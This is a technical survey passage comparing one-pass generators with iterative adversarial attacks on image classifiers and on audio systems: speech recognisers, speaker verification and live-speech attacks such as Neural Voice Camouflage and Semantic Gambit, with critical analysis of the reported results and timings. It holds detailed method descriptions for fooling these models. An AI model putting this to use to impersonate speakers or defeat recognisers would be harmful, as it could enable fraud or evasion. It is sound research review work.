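*ROOM*, a 2022 paper by Guesmi, Khasawneh and colleagues, splits the attack into two stages. The offline stage does the slow preparation before the input is known, which gives the online stage a head start. The online stage then adapts the perturbation to the input within the time available. This method is a compromise between a universal perturbation and a full iterative attack.

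The split helps only if the prepared starting point is closer to a working perturbation than the unaltered image. A starting point that works well against the surrogate may not do so against the victim, so saving steps doesn't necessarily improve transfer.

### The Everywhere attack against two generators

The greatest advantage claimed for generators is in targeted transfer. *Everywhere Attack* tested this claim with an addition to existing iterative attacks. The method starts from the observation that different classifiers rely on different parts of an image to recognize the target class, so it tries to put evidence for the target in every part of the image.

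At each step, the attack divides the image into 16 blocks, picks nine at random and places each on an otherwise blank image. It then pushes these nine images and the complete one towards the same target class. With VGG-16 as the surrogate and ordinary cross-entropy as the loss, the surrogate's area of attention covered 38% of ResNet-50's without the blocks and 65% with them.

The comparison with TTP and C-GSP used ten target classes, an L∞ budget of 16 on the 0-to-255 scale and ResNet-50 as the surrogate. All the iterative attacks used the block scheme. Logit raises the target class's raw score, SupHigh also suppresses other likely classes, and CFM mixes features from other images into the surrogate's layers.

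| Attack | Inception-v3 | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | Swin | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit, iterative | 22.8% | 83.1% | 74.0% | 35.8% | 53.9% |
| SupHigh, iterative | 19.0% | 87.5% | 85.5% | 39.4% | 57.9% |
| CFM, iterative | 59.0% | 93.7% | 90.0% | 59.3% | 75.5% |
| TTP, generator | 39.8% | 79.5% | 75.4% | 44.6% | 59.8% |
| C-GSP, generator | 30.1% | 67.5% | 57.0% | 34.4% | 47.3% |

Five of the six iterative attacks tested had a higher average than C-GSP, but only CFM beat TTP's average. SupHigh beat TTP on DenseNet-121 and VGG-16 but clearly lost to it on Inception-v3 and Swin, a transformer. A generator can therefore transfer better than a good iterative attack, especially to less similar models, but it doesn't always.

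CFM's lead comes more from CFM itself than from the blocks. In a separate test with random target classes and the same four victims, CFM averaged 60.9% without the blocks and 69.8% with them. With the blocks, each of the attack's 200 steps used ten images, so the attack needed 2,000 gradients per photograph instead of 200. The paper compares the two versions at the same number of steps, so it doesn't show whether CFM without the blocks could have caught up if given the same computation.

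The generators had different advantages. TTP used ten single-class generators that its authors had released. C-GSP used one network retrained on ImageNet's training images for the ten classes, so it didn't have to cover hundreds of classes. Most of the iterative attacks used only the photograph being attacked and the surrogate, although CFM also used other photographs in the batch. The paper concedes that a trained generator is computationally far more efficient than an iterative attack.

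### The 2026 benchmark

Wang and colleagues tested both families on the same 1,000 images and victim models, with the same budget. The averages below separate three unseen convolutional networks from four unseen transformer-based models. MEF computes gradients at several nearby points, OPS adds random changes to the surrogate, and L2T learns which image transformations to combine at each step. M3D trains its generator against two classifiers and tries to reduce the disagreement between them.

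| Goal | Attack | Kind | Convolutional networks | Transformer-based models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | Momentum | Iterative | 49.6% | 22.8% |
| Untargeted | Momentum and input diversity | Iterative | 64.8% | 40.5% |
| Untargeted | MEF | Iterative | 93.6% | 81.6% |
| Untargeted | OPS | Iterative | 98.7% | 94.8% |
| Untargeted | CDA | Generator | 97.8% | 60.8% |
| Untargeted | LTP | Generator | 99.0% | 78.9% |
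| Untargeted | GE-AdvGAN | Generator | 86.7% | 23.8% |
| Targeted | Everywhere | Iterative | 60.5% | 49.1% |
| Targeted | L2T | Iterative | 82.8% | 73.7% |
| Targeted | TTP | Generator | 52.3% | 24.7% |
| Targeted | M3D | Generator | 76.0% | 51.3% |

The best untargeted generator, LTP, matched the best iterative attack on convolutional networks but was 16 points worse on the transformer-based models. GE-AdvGAN fell much further behind, although it still did much better than momentum with input diversity on convolutional networks.

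In targeted attacks, M3D beat the Everywhere attack on both groups and lost to L2T on both. L2T also far outperformed Everywhere in Wang and colleagues' results, although they describe Everywhere as the best input-transformation method. L2T was designed for untargeted attacks, so methods designed for targeted attacks aren't always the strongest baselines.

Wang and colleagues warn against comparing different categories of attack directly, since attackers can combine them. The untargeted iterative attacks all ran for ten steps, but their computation may still differ because one step may require a single gradient or many. The benchmark gives no running times, so readers can't compare which attack is best in a fixed time, as Suya and colleagues recommend. It also doesn't report which images the generators were trained on or how many target classes they covered.

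These results may understate how well some generators perform. TTP succeeded on only 71.1% of images on ResNet-50, while Naseer and colleagues reported 96–97% when they trained and tested it on that model. GE-AdvGAN succeeded on 68.1% of images on ResNet-50 and 90.1% on VGG-16, which would be odd if ResNet-50 was its surrogate. Wang and colleagues recommend newer ResNet weights that are more robust than those used in many earlier papers, so a generator trained against the old weights would succeed less often against the new ones.

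The iterative results have a similar problem. The targeted Logit attack fooled its own surrogate only 57.2% of the time after 300 steps, whereas in Niu and colleagues' experiments momentum alone reached 98.1% on a ResNet-50 in ten steps. The benchmark makes it hard to argue that generators are better in general, but the small differences it shows between generators and iterative attacks may come from the implementations.

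### Ten hours of training or 1.45 seconds per image

Liu and colleagues report that M3D needs about ten hours and 50,000 images to train a generator for one target class. They report an average targeted success rate of 83.0% for S4ST, which took 1.45 seconds to run 900 steps. The 1.45 seconds is presumably per image, because 900 gradients would take 0.9 seconds at Niu and colleagues' rate of about one per millisecond.

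If a trained generator takes about a millisecond per image, the break-even point with S4ST for ten hours of training is 36,000/1.449, or about 24,800 images. An attacker with fewer images for that target class saves time with S4ST.

Liu and colleagues compare S4ST with an earlier method, H-Aug, which took about 5.6 seconds and succeeded 68.8% of the time. The generator's total time would equal H-Aug's at about 6,400 images.

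The iterative method is faster when the attack has many target classes. S4ST would need about 24 minutes for 1,000 images, whatever their targets. If every image had a different target class, M3D would need 1,000 generators and 10,000 hours of training, or about 14 months on one machine. A generator that covers all classes, such as CAG, avoids the need to train one for each class.

Liu and colleagues also object that generators often learn from the victim model's own training images, which a black-box attacker might not have. The objection is fair, but S4ST's surrogate also had to learn from images, and if surrogate and victim both learned from ImageNet, S4ST benefits from the shared data too. However, an attacker can download a trained surrogate and use it for every target class, while M3D needs the images again to train each new generator.

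With a live camera, the training cost matters less, since S4ST's 1.45 seconds is about 36 times the 40 milliseconds between frames.

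## One-pass generators for recorded audio

An attacker has the whole recording before computing the perturbation, just as with a photograph, so a one-pass generator can treat both in much the same way. But recordings vary in length, the order of the sounds carries meaning, and the norms used for images are poor measures of what people hear.

### How sound differs from images

An audio generator should ideally accept recordings of different lengths, because stretching a recording changes its speed and pitch, whereas resizing a photograph to 224 × 224 pixels doesn't change what it shows. The generator must also account for the order of sounds, since a speech recogniser uses earlier sounds to interpret later ones, and the same noise can have different effects at different moments.

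In a one-second recording with 16,000 values, a click that changes one value by 0.03 has the same L∞ norm as a continuous hiss that jumps between +0.03 and −0.03, although the hiss is far more noticeable. The L2 norm does separate them, since it is √16,000, or about 126, times as large for the hiss. But *SoK: The Faults in our ASRs* (Abdullah, Warren et al., 2020) points out that a sound can be jarring and still have a small L2 norm, because the human ear doesn't respond linearly.

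A better limit uses masking, the way a loud sound hides quieter ones at nearby frequencies. Qin, Carlini and colleagues, in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019), computed how loud a perturbation could be at each frequency in each short stretch of sound before people would hear it. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) uses the same kind of limit. Perturbations limited this way can still be audible. In a listening test with 25 people, reported in *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023), listeners rated 82% of the original recordings as clean, compared with 36% of those attacked with a masking limit. Perturbations limited by the L2 norm were much easier to detect.

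*A Study of the Removability of Speaker-Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) trains a one-pass generator with a perceptual loss, which penalises audible damage to the sound quality. The two generators described below use simpler limits.

### FAPG: one generator for every target class

Xie and colleagues called their generator FAPG, for fast audio adversarial perturbation generator, and published the final version at the AAAI conference in 2021. It uses Wave-U-Net, a network that other researchers designed to separate a recording into its sources. Like CAG's U-Net, it shrinks its input and then enlarges it, but it works directly on the sound wave. Each of its five shrinking blocks halves the number of time steps. The network slides the same weights along the signal, so it can process recordings of any length.

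FAPG sets the target class by joining a learned map for that class to the signal at the narrowest point of the network, whereas CAG adds full-size class planes at the input. Unlike CAG, FAPG doesn't need the true class.

FAPG saves memory mostly because of where its maps are placed. Separate generators for 109 speakers would take up 259 MB, or about 2.4 MB each. FAPG needs one generator and 109 maps, which total 3.53 MB, so each map takes up about 11 kB. With ten speech commands, the total falls from 23.8 MB to 2.4 MB. One second of sound at 16,000 values per second has 500 time steps left after five halvings. If a map holds one four-byte number per step, ten maps add 0.02 MB, which matches the reported total. FAPG therefore saves space with two or more target classes, while CAG needs at least eight.

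Each of these maps has a fixed length, so it fits only recordings of that length unless the attacker crops or stretches the map. The experiments don't show this drawback because Xie and colleagues cropped all command recordings to 1 second, speaker recordings to 1.75 seconds and environmental sounds to about 3.2 seconds. Wave-U-Net can handle varying lengths, but they didn't test whether FAPG as a whole can.

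### The loss and the shrinking bound

For a recording x, a target class t and a classifier F, FAPG computes a perturbation δ and minimises

Loss = CrossEntropy(t, F(x + δ)) + β · ‖δ‖₂

with β = 0.1. Before adding δ to the recording, it clips every value to the range from −τ to +τ. The bound τ starts at 0.1 and falls to 0.05 after 3,000 training steps. For commands and speakers it falls again, to 0.03, after 7,000.

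Xie and colleagues report that shrinking the bound improved training in practice, but they don't explain why. A likely reason is that clipping blocks the gradient. If the generator outputs 0.08 and the bound is 0.03, changing the output to 0.07 doesn't change the clipped perturbation, so the classifier's response doesn't show which way to adjust the output. With a bound of 0.1, the output isn't clipped and the gradient can reach the generator.

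Training takes 10,000 steps of 100 recordings each, and all the recordings in a step share one random target class. Each class's map is updated about 1,000 times when there are ten classes, but only about 92 times when there are 109 speakers. FAPG still had its highest attack success rate on the speaker task, so its success probably depends mostly on the shared network.

A fixed bound allows a perturbation that is larger relative to a quiet recording than to a loud one. Xie and colleagues report that the perturbation's peak is about −30 decibels relative to the recording's peak for commands and speakers, or about 3% of it. For environmental sounds it is −18 decibels, or about 13%. The ratio is four times as high although the bound is only 1.7 times as high, because the environmental recordings are quieter.

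### FAPG's two timing tests

The first test gave each attack 0.065 seconds, and the second gave each as long as it needed. All attacks were targeted and white-box, and they had the same L∞ budget.

| Attack | Speech commands | Speakers | Environmental sounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method, 0.05 s | 11.9% | 1.7% | 14.5% |
| Projected gradient descent, at most 0.065 s | 12.0% | 1.0% | 10.1% |
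| Carlini-Wagner, at most 0.065 s | 13.3% | 11.1% | 11.4% |
| FAPG, 0.05 s | 97.8% | 98.4% | 92.9% |
| Projected gradient descent, ample time | 96.0% in 1.36 s | 97.5% in 4.33 s | 91.7% in 1.85 s |
| Carlini-Wagner, ample time | 97.9% in 9.16 s | 98.1% in 10.74 s | 92.6% in 4.69 s |

In white-box attacks, FAPG succeeds about as often as iterative attacks given ample time, but it was 27 to 87 times as fast as projected gradient descent and 94 to 215 times as fast as Carlini-Wagner. The paper's headline figure of 214 times comes from the comparison with Carlini-Wagner on speaker recognition.

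The 0.065-second test is less informative than it looks because it compares a trained generator with iterative attacks that have taken only one step. Xie and colleagues chose that limit to match the approximate time for one iteration. Carlini and Wagner had already shown on images that a single step rarely reaches a chosen target class. A limit of half a second, enough for seven or eight steps, would have shown how quickly the iterative attacks catch up.

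Some of the low scores may be pure chance. During training, Xie and colleagues drew the target from all the classes without excluding the true one. If they did the same in the tests, an attack with no effect would succeed 10% of the time for commands and environmental sounds and 0.9% of the time (one in 109) for speakers. Projected gradient descent scored very close to these rates after one step. Excluding the cases where the target was the true class would lower FAPG's 97.8% on commands by only about a quarter of a point.

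Projected gradient descent needs 4.33 seconds for a 1.75-second recording of a speaker, so Xie and colleagues conclude that iterative attacks are too slow for real-time use. This doesn't hold for all three tasks, since the same method needs 1.85 seconds for a 3.2-second recording of environmental sounds, a real-time factor of about 0.6.

FAPG takes 0.05 seconds on every task, although the longest recordings are three times as long as the shortest. This suggests that much of that time doesn't depend on the recording's length. The paper doesn't report the hardware, batch size or training time.

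FAPG also needs the whole recording before it can start. Xie and colleagues designed a universal attack, UAPG, to avoid this wait. They tested only UAPG on unseen models, so how well FAPG's perturbations transfer is unknown.

### FAAG: optimising only the opening

FAPG's table of classes doesn't suit a speech recogniser, which can output any sentence. An iterative attack can target any phrase without training. *FAAG* (Miao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) speeds up such an attack by perturbing only the beginning of the recording.

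Their victim model was DeepSpeech, an open-source recogniser that divides a recording into short overlapping windows and assigns a character or a blank to each. FAAG first transcribes the original recording to find out how many windows the speaker uses per character. It then estimates how much of the recording the target phrase needs:

length = (windows / characters in the transcript) × characters in the phrase × step between windows

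Suppose a four-second recording has 200 windows, one every 0.02 seconds, and a transcript of 50 characters. Each character then takes four windows, so a 15-character phrase needs 60 windows, or 1.2 seconds. FAAG uses Carlini and Wagner's audio method to optimise the perturbation for those 1.2 seconds and leaves the other 2.8 seconds unchanged. It also adds a long pause or the word "and" after the phrase to keep the recogniser from joining it to the speaker's own words.

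Miao and colleagues tested this on 100 recordings, with 1,000 iterations each and one GPU. The baseline perturbs the whole recording.

| Length of phrase | Share of recording perturbed | FAAG, 100 recordings | Baseline, 100 recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 characters | 30% | 17 min 42 s | 70 min 25 s |
| 15 characters | 46% | 26 min 9 s | 70 min 45 s |
| 25 characters | 70% | 41 min 14 s | 71 min 49 s |

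FAAG's generation time falls slightly faster than the share of the recording it perturbs. For the 15-character phrase, it takes about 16 seconds per recording instead of 42. This is a useful gain for an attacker with one GPU, but it is still over 300 times as long as FAPG's 0.05 seconds. Without a GPU, FAAG took 26 minutes to generate ten perturbations, or 2.6 minutes each.

FAAG's accuracy for this phrase was 91.3%, about the same as the baseline's 89.1%. Accuracy here is the share of the phrase's characters that the recogniser transcribed as intended, so it isn't an attack success rate in the usual sense. An attack that gets one letter wrong in a 15-character phrase scores 93%, even though the phrase is wrong. FAAG's perturbations were stronger, with a distortion of 35 decibels on the paper's scale compared with the baseline's 29, or about twice the amplitude.

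The method works only when the phrase is at the beginning. When Miao and colleagues placed it at the end, accuracy was always below 25%, and the attack failed completely when they placed it in the middle. They suggest that the earlier words influence how the recogniser transcribes the later ones, through its language model.

The paper also calls FAAG "transferable", but in the sense that it can speed up another iterative attack, which took 21 minutes instead of 30 in the paper's test. All the experiments had white-box access to DeepSpeech.

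### Perturbing a codec's latents

FAPG computes a perturbation value for every point of the sound wave. *Exploiting Neural Audio Codec Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks*, by Bhattacharya, Krishnamurthy and Rattani, instead changes a compressed version of the recording and turns the result back into sound. *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (2026) also changes a compressed version, but it uses iterative optimisation and aims to make the attack survive compression.

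A neural audio codec is a pair of networks that compress sound and restore it. In the Descript Audio Codec (DAC), as described in *ADNAC* (2025), an encoder turns the sound wave into a shorter sequence of lists of numbers, called latents. A quantizer replaces these with entries from a fixed codebook, and a decoder reconstructs the sound. *Probing Low Frame Rate Degradation in Neural Audio Codecs* (2026) explains that the encoder's strides, the factors by which its blocks shorten the signal, determine the length of the sequence. If the strides multiply to 320, one second of sound at 16,000 values per second becomes 50 time steps.

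Bhattacharya and colleagues use the 16,000-value version of DAC, with a compression of about 320 times, and keep its weights fixed. The attack has four stages:

1. The encoder turns the recording x into latents z.
2. A generator G takes z and a representation of the target, and outputs a change δ.
3. The decoder turns z + δ into a new recording.
4. During training, the victim model classifies this recording, and the gradient of the loss flows back to the generator.

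The attack skips the quantizer because choosing a codebook entry has no useful gradient. For the same reason, the researchers used operations that gradients can pass through to rebuild the victim model's preprocessing, which converts sound into a map of its frequencies over time. The generator's output starts close to zero, and the generator clips every value of δ to the range from −2 to 2.

The latents have fewer time steps than the sound wave but may not be lower-dimensional overall, although the paper describes them that way. The generator's first layers are 1,024 channels wide, and if the latents have the same width, one second of sound becomes 50 × 1,024 = 51,200 numbers, over three times as many as in the sound wave. Much of the codec's compression comes from the quantizer, which this attack leaves out. The generator may still be faster because it has far fewer time steps to process.

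### A loss for classes and for voices

The training loss has three terms:

Loss = L_adv + λ₁ · L_margin + λ₂ · ‖δ‖₂ / B

where B is the batch size and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. For a classifier, L_adv is the cross-entropy for the target class. The margin term works like Carlini and Wagner's and measures how far the target class falls short of outscoring every other class by m.

Suppose the target class scores 8, the only other class scores 4 and m is 5. The cross-entropy is then only about 0.02, but the margin term is 1, so the generator keeps learning to raise the target's score.

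Speaker verification has no fixed list of classes. The victim model turns a recording into a vector and accepts the speaker if this vector is similar enough to a stored one, so the generator takes the target speaker's vector instead of a class label. L_adv measures how far the new recording's vector is from the target's, and the margin term requires it to be closer to the target's vector than to the original speaker's. In principle, such a generator could imitate a speaker absent from its training data, as GAKer can target an object it wasn't trained on. The paper doesn't report a separate test of this.

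The third term limits the size of the change to the latents, but nothing in the loss limits the change to the sound itself.

### Results on four tasks

Bhattacharya and colleagues tested the generator on spoken words, urban noises, city scenes and speaker verification. The victim models were convolutional networks for urban noises and scenes, and a transformer for words. CGAN, published in 2021, is another one-pass generator. Each cell gives the untargeted attack success rate, then the targeted one.

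| Attack | Spoken words | Urban noises | City scenes | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 8.9 / 3.6% | 44.9 / 12.2% | 84.0 / 14.7% | 9.3 / 2.1% |
| Projected gradient descent | 45.7 / 12.6% | 50.1 / 30.2% | 92.2 / 77.3% | 99.6 / 12.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 77.6 / 66.2% | 94.7 / 92.2% | 99.8 / 96.7% | 100.0 / 82.6% |
| FAPG | 82.1 / 80.8% | 97.9 / 96.5% | 97.0 / 95.8% | 81.0 / 78.4% |
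| CGAN | 93.7 / 93.6% | 79.8 / 77.1% | 98.3 / 96.0% | training failed |
| Codec generator | 96.6 / 77.7% | 99.1 / 97.2% | 100.0 / 94.1% | 100.0 / 99.8% |

The codec generator had the highest untargeted rate on all four tasks, but the highest targeted rate on only two. Its clearest success was against speaker verification, where it beat FAPG by 21 points and Carlini-Wagner by 17. On urban noises it beat FAPG by 0.65 points, or about six of the 936 test recordings. On spoken words it was 16 points behind CGAN and three behind FAPG. The researchers suggest that a short word depends on localised sounds, which are harder to change through the latents than a continuous scene or a voice.

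The untargeted success rates for scenes overstate the attack's effect, because the paper counts every misclassified recording as a success and the victim model misclassified 23% of the scenes before any attack.

### Testing the 24-fold speed-up

The paper claims that its generator is up to 24 times as fast as earlier generators. The times below are in milliseconds per recording.

| Attack | Spoken words | Urban noises | City scenes | Speakers |
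|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 951 | 714 | 1,890 | 80 |
| Projected gradient descent | 2,488 | 1,240 | 6,550 | 1,980 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 13,273 | 6,140 | 38,550 | 66,200 |
| FAPG | 15.3 | 4.8 | 9.7 | 80 |
| CGAN | 15.8 | 23.7 | 23.2 | – |
| Codec generator | 6.7 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 3.5 |
| Codec generator's speed-up over FAPG | 2.3× | 1.2× | 1.7× | 23× |

The codec generator's headline speed-up over FAPG comes from speaker verification alone. On the other three tasks, the generator was only 1.2 to 2.3 times as fast as FAPG. The claimed speed-up of 18,900 times over Carlini-Wagner also comes from speaker verification, and on the other tasks it ranges from about 1,600 to 6,900 times.

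FAPG's time of 80 milliseconds on the speaker task is unexpected. Longer recordings could slow FAPG, which processes the whole sound wave, but they should also have slowed the codec generator, which had its shortest time on that task. Bhattacharya and colleagues used two kinds of GPU and don't say which attack ran on which.

### What the clock includes

Generation time doesn't rise with the length of the recording. The codec generator took 6.7 milliseconds for a one-second spoken word and 5.6 milliseconds for a ten-second city scene.

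Independent measurements of DAC make the reported 5.6 milliseconds for a ten-second scene hard to explain. *DualCodec* (2025) reports a real-time factor of 0.005 for encoding and 0.004 for decoding on an A100 GPU, with one recording at a time. *FlexiCodec* (2025) reports 0.004 and 0.002 on an older V100, and *HE-NAC* (2026) reports 0.0066 for a DAC model with 85 million parameters. At these rates, running the codec takes 6 to 9 milliseconds for a one-second word, close to the reported 6.7. For a ten-second scene it takes 60 to 90 milliseconds, at least ten times the reported figure.

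Different versions of DAC and different GPUs could explain part of this gap, but probably not all of it. The researchers may have shortened the scenes, divided the time for a whole batch by the number of recordings, or timed the generator without DAC's encoder and decoder. If they left out the codec, the comparison with FAPG is unfair, because FAPG outputs sound directly. Adding 60 milliseconds for the codec would make FAPG, at 9.7 milliseconds, about six or seven times as fast on scenes.

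The times for the gradient attacks are also strange. Projected gradient descent ran for ten iterations and the fast gradient sign method for one, but on the three tasks other than speaker verification, projected gradient descent took only 1.7 to 3.5 times as long. A fixed delay of roughly 0.7 to 1.4 seconds per recording would explain this, perhaps from loading files or setting up the attack. The generators can't have had the same delay, since they finished in a few milliseconds. There is also no sign of it in speaker verification, where projected gradient descent took 25 times as long as the fast gradient sign method.

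The codec would also run slowly on the phone that Xie and colleagues imagined an attacker using. *Measurement-Based Bitrate-Energy-Quality Analysis of Neural Audio Codec Decoders on Laptop and Phone* (2026) found that DAC took 18.4 milliseconds to decode one second of sound on a laptop but 748 milliseconds on a phone's processor, so decoding alone would take about three quarters of the recording's duration.

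Although the attack is fast, it also can't run on a live stream in its present form, because DAC doesn't support streaming. *FlowDec* (2025) explains that DAC's networks are non-causal, meaning they use later sound to process earlier sound.

### Weaker baselines and unmatched distortion

The iterative attacks on spoken commands succeeded much less often in 2026 than in 2021. The targeted success rate of projected gradient descent fell from 96.0% to 12.6%, and Carlini-Wagner's fell from 97.9% to 66.2%. The change of victim model partly explains the drop, since the 2021 model was a small convolutional network that chose among ten words and the 2026 model is a transformer that recognises 35.

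Bhattacharya and colleagues also gave the baseline attacks less favourable settings than Xie and colleagues did. Xie and colleagues allowed projected gradient descent a budget of 0.03 on this task and, at 0.065 seconds per iteration, about 21 iterations. Bhattacharya and colleagues allowed a budget of 0.01 and ten iterations. They also set the step size to 0.01, the whole budget, so a perturbation that starts from zero can only take the values −0.01, 0 and +0.01 at each point. They ran Carlini-Wagner for 50 iterations with a single value of the constant c, instead of searching for a good one. Stronger baselines with more iterations would have taken longer to run, so the reported speed-ups could be larger, but the differences in success would probably shrink.

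FAPG's targeted success rate was also lower in the later paper on two of the three comparable tasks, falling from 97.8% to 80.8% on spoken commands and from 98.4% to 78.4% on speaker recognition. It rose slightly on urban noises. The later paper gives no perturbation budget for FAPG or CGAN, so the cause could be a tighter budget, a harder victim model or a less careful implementation.

The codec generator's budget limits only the change to the latents. A latent change of 2 has no fixed size in the sound wave, so it can't be compared with the 0.01 allowed for projected gradient descent. The decoder also alters the recording slightly even when δ is zero. The paper doesn't report how often this alteration alone fools the victim models, nor does it include a signal-to-noise ratio or a listening test. The experiments don't test its claim that changing latents avoids audible artifacts, though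 the claim is plausible because the decoder learned to produce natural sound. The generator's higher success rates might be due to louder or more noticeable changes.

Its transferability is equally uncertain, because Bhattacharya and colleagues trained and tested it against the same victim model on each task and left black-box transfer to future work. Like SCGA's teacher, the final generator uses a running average of its recent weights, which they say produces "highly transferable" perturbations.

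## Attacks on speech while it is being spoken

FAPG and the codec generator both need a complete recording before they can generate a perturbation. An attack on live speech has to generate one for sound that the speaker hasn't made yet.

Gong and colleagues use a small example to explain why such an attack can work. Each recording consists of two successive values, and the recordings fall into two clusters. To fool the classifier, the attacker must raise the second value in one cluster and lower it in the other. The first value reveals the cluster, so the attacker knows which way to push the second value before it arrives. The attacker needs to predict only which perturbation will work, not the sound itself.

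The three attacks in this section are all untargeted.

### Imitating an attack that has heard everything

Gong and colleagues attacked a model that recognises ten spoken commands, such as "stop" and "go", in one-second recordings. The attacker could query the model without limit and see its confidence scores, but not its gradients. The perturbation was five bursts of noise, each 0.01 seconds long, and the generator controlled only their timing.

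Such a generator is hard to train by trial and error, because it finds out whether an attack worked only when the recording ends. Asking the victim model earlier doesn't help, since its answer to half a word is unreliable. Gong and colleagues used imitation learning instead:

1. A slow attack, called the expert, searches the whole recording for the five best moments.
2. Those moments become the correct answer at every point in the recording. The generator learns to give the same answer after hearing only the beginning.
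3. During an attack, the generator revises its five estimates as sound arrives, and plays a burst as soon as its estimated moment has come or passed.

The expert keeps ten candidate answers and improves them over 75 rounds. If each candidate takes one query per round, the expert makes about 750 queries per recording, or about 15 million for the more than 20,000 training recordings. The generator makes no queries once it is trained.

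The time for one forward pass determines how often the generator can act. If a pass takes t seconds and sound arrives at f values per second, each pass must produce at least the next f × t values together. At 16,000 values per second, a 5-millisecond pass must produce at least 80 values. Gong and colleagues' groups of 160 values allow 10 milliseconds per pass at that rate.

They call this batch processing, although each batch contains successive moments of one recording, unlike the batches of separate images used in image attacks. Larger batches also make forecasting harder, because the last value in each batch is further in the future.

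At the loudest setting, the generator changed the model's answer 43.5% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the expert. The bursts filled only 5% of each recording but were audible, and Gong and colleagues compare them to the buzz of an ordinary loudspeaker. They added the bursts digitally and did not simulate how sound weakens and distorts as it crosses a room.

Most of the generator's timing error came from imperfect imitation of the expert rather than from being unable to hear ahead. On average, it played its bursts 0.1135 seconds away from the expert's moments, and its estimates were still off by 0.1091 seconds after it had heard the entire recording. The imitation was imperfect partly because the expert gives different answers when it searches the same recording twice. Better training might have helped more than hearing further ahead, although timing error is only a rough guide to success.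 In one example, the generator had already played three of its five bursts before its estimates settled.

### Neural Voice Camouflage

Chiquier, Mao and Vondrick (2021), in *Real-Time Neural Voice Camouflage*, built a generator for conversation, where speech is not limited to a fixed list of words. It disrupts whole sentences so that people in a room can talk without nearby devices transcribing them. The researchers judged it infeasible to predict the coming speech and then attack the prediction, because a sentence can continue in too many ways. Their generator instead directly predicts a single perturbation that should disrupt transcription however the sentence continues.

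The training objective is

maximise the average of L(f(xₜ + g(xₜ₋ᵣ₋δ)), yₜ)

Here xₜ is the speech up to time t, yₜ its correct transcript, f the speech recogniser and g the generator. The perturbation lasts r seconds, and δ is the time allowed for recording, computing and playing. L is the connectionist temporal classification (CTC) loss, which is high when the recogniser assigns the correct transcript a low total probability across all possible timings of its characters.

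Both r and δ are 0.5 seconds, and the generator's input is the last two seconds of speech. It uses the speech from 0 to 2 seconds to generate the first perturbation, which plays from 2.5 to 3 seconds, and the speech from 0.5 to 2.5 seconds to generate the next. Each perturbation therefore covers speech no more than one second past the end of the input. A forward pass takes 0.014 seconds, so nearly all of the half-second delay is an allowance for the microphone and loudspeaker.

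The perturbation's amplitude never exceeds 0.8% of the speech's peak, a level that Chiquier and colleagues compare to a quiet air conditioner. People who transcribed the recordings made only 4% more errors when the perturbation was present. Training took about two days on eight GPUs.

Researchers usually measure attacks on transcription by the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. If a recogniser turns "send the report by noon" into "send a report noon", it gets one word wrong and misses another, so the rate is 2/5, or 40%. The rate can exceed 100% if the recogniser adds enough extra words.

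Chiquier and colleagues trained the generator against DeepSpeech and also tested it, without retraining, on wav2vec 2.0, a recogniser pretrained on unlabelled speech. The gradient attacks had white-box access to both models.

| Attack | DeepSpeech | wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3% | 3.8% |
| White noise of the same amplitude | 12.8% | 3.9% |
| Gradient attack computed on past speech, applied to later speech | 20.5% | 44.4% |
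| Neural Voice Camouflage | 80.2% | 28.0% |
| Gradient attack on the complete recording | 100.9% | 94.5% |

On DeepSpeech, a predictive generator did far better than a delayed gradient attack. The gradient attack couldn't run in real time because it needed about three seconds of computing for every two seconds of speech. It beat the generator on wav2vec 2.0, but there it had access to the victim model's gradients, which the generator lacked.

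To test whether the generator adapts to the speaker, Chiquier and colleagues also added each perturbation to a different person's recording. The word error rate on DeepSpeech fell from 80.2% to 35.0%. Most of the effect therefore depends on matching the perturbation to the speech, but about a third of the added errors remained without a match. Long words were generally easier to disrupt than short ones. "Remembered" became almost unrecognisable, while common words such as "the" and "they" were often still recognised.

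A third device recorded a speaker together with the perturbation in two real rooms. The paper shows examples of the attack working but gives no overall error rate. *VSMask* (2023) later used the same kind of prediction to protect live speech from voice cloning rather than from transcription.

The objective assumes that the generator receives clean speech even while its own sound is playing in the room. An attacker who knows what the loudspeaker played could try to subtract it, as telephones do to cancel echoes, but the training does not include this step.

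### Semantic Gambit adds a forecast of the words

Xie, Cullen and colleagues take the opposite view of that problem. They assume that the attacker can't hear clean speech once the perturbation starts, so their attack, Semantic Gambit, listens only once. It divides each recording into four parts:

- a prefix of one to four seconds, during which the attacker listens
- a delay of 0, 0.5 or 1 second for computing
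- a window of three seconds, in which the perturbation plays
- the rest of the recording, which the attack leaves alone

With a two-second prefix and a half-second delay, the perturbation runs from 2.5 to 5.5 seconds. It must therefore work on sound up to 3.5 seconds after the end of the generator's input, compared with one second for Neural Voice Camouflage.

To look that far ahead, the attack uses the language model's forecast mentioned earlier. The victim model, wav2vec 2.0, transcribes the prefix, and Llama 3 8B, released in 2024, extends the transcript by up to 15 tokens, or pieces of words. The generator then receives a compact description of the prefix's sound, the characters of its transcript and the characters of the forecast.

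Two layers of the generator let every stretch of sound and every character influence one another. The next stage compresses the result into 16 lists of numbers, whatever the length of the prefix, and the last stage turns these into three seconds of sound. Training adjusts the generator to raise the victim's CTC loss. A final step scales the perturbation to a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels, using the actual loudness of the coming three seconds. A live attacker would have to estimate that loudness, but estimating it from the prefix would typically shift the ratio by only 1.3 decibels.

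The forecast adds general knowledge of how sentences continue, which would be hard for a generator to learn from 100 hours of speech. The language model works only from what the attacker has already heard, so its forecast gives the attacker no new evidence about this speaker.

### The baselines and the main results

Xie, Cullen and colleagues compared Semantic Gambit with several attacks using the same budget:

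- Sound only: the same generator with all text removed.
- Rebuilt Camouflage: their own version of Chiquier and colleagues' generator, trained against wav2vec 2.0.
- Universal: a universal perturbation optimised against wav2vec 2.0.
- True words: the same generator with the victim's transcript of the coming three seconds in place of the forecast.
- Offline gradient: 40 steps of projected gradient descent with access to the complete recording.

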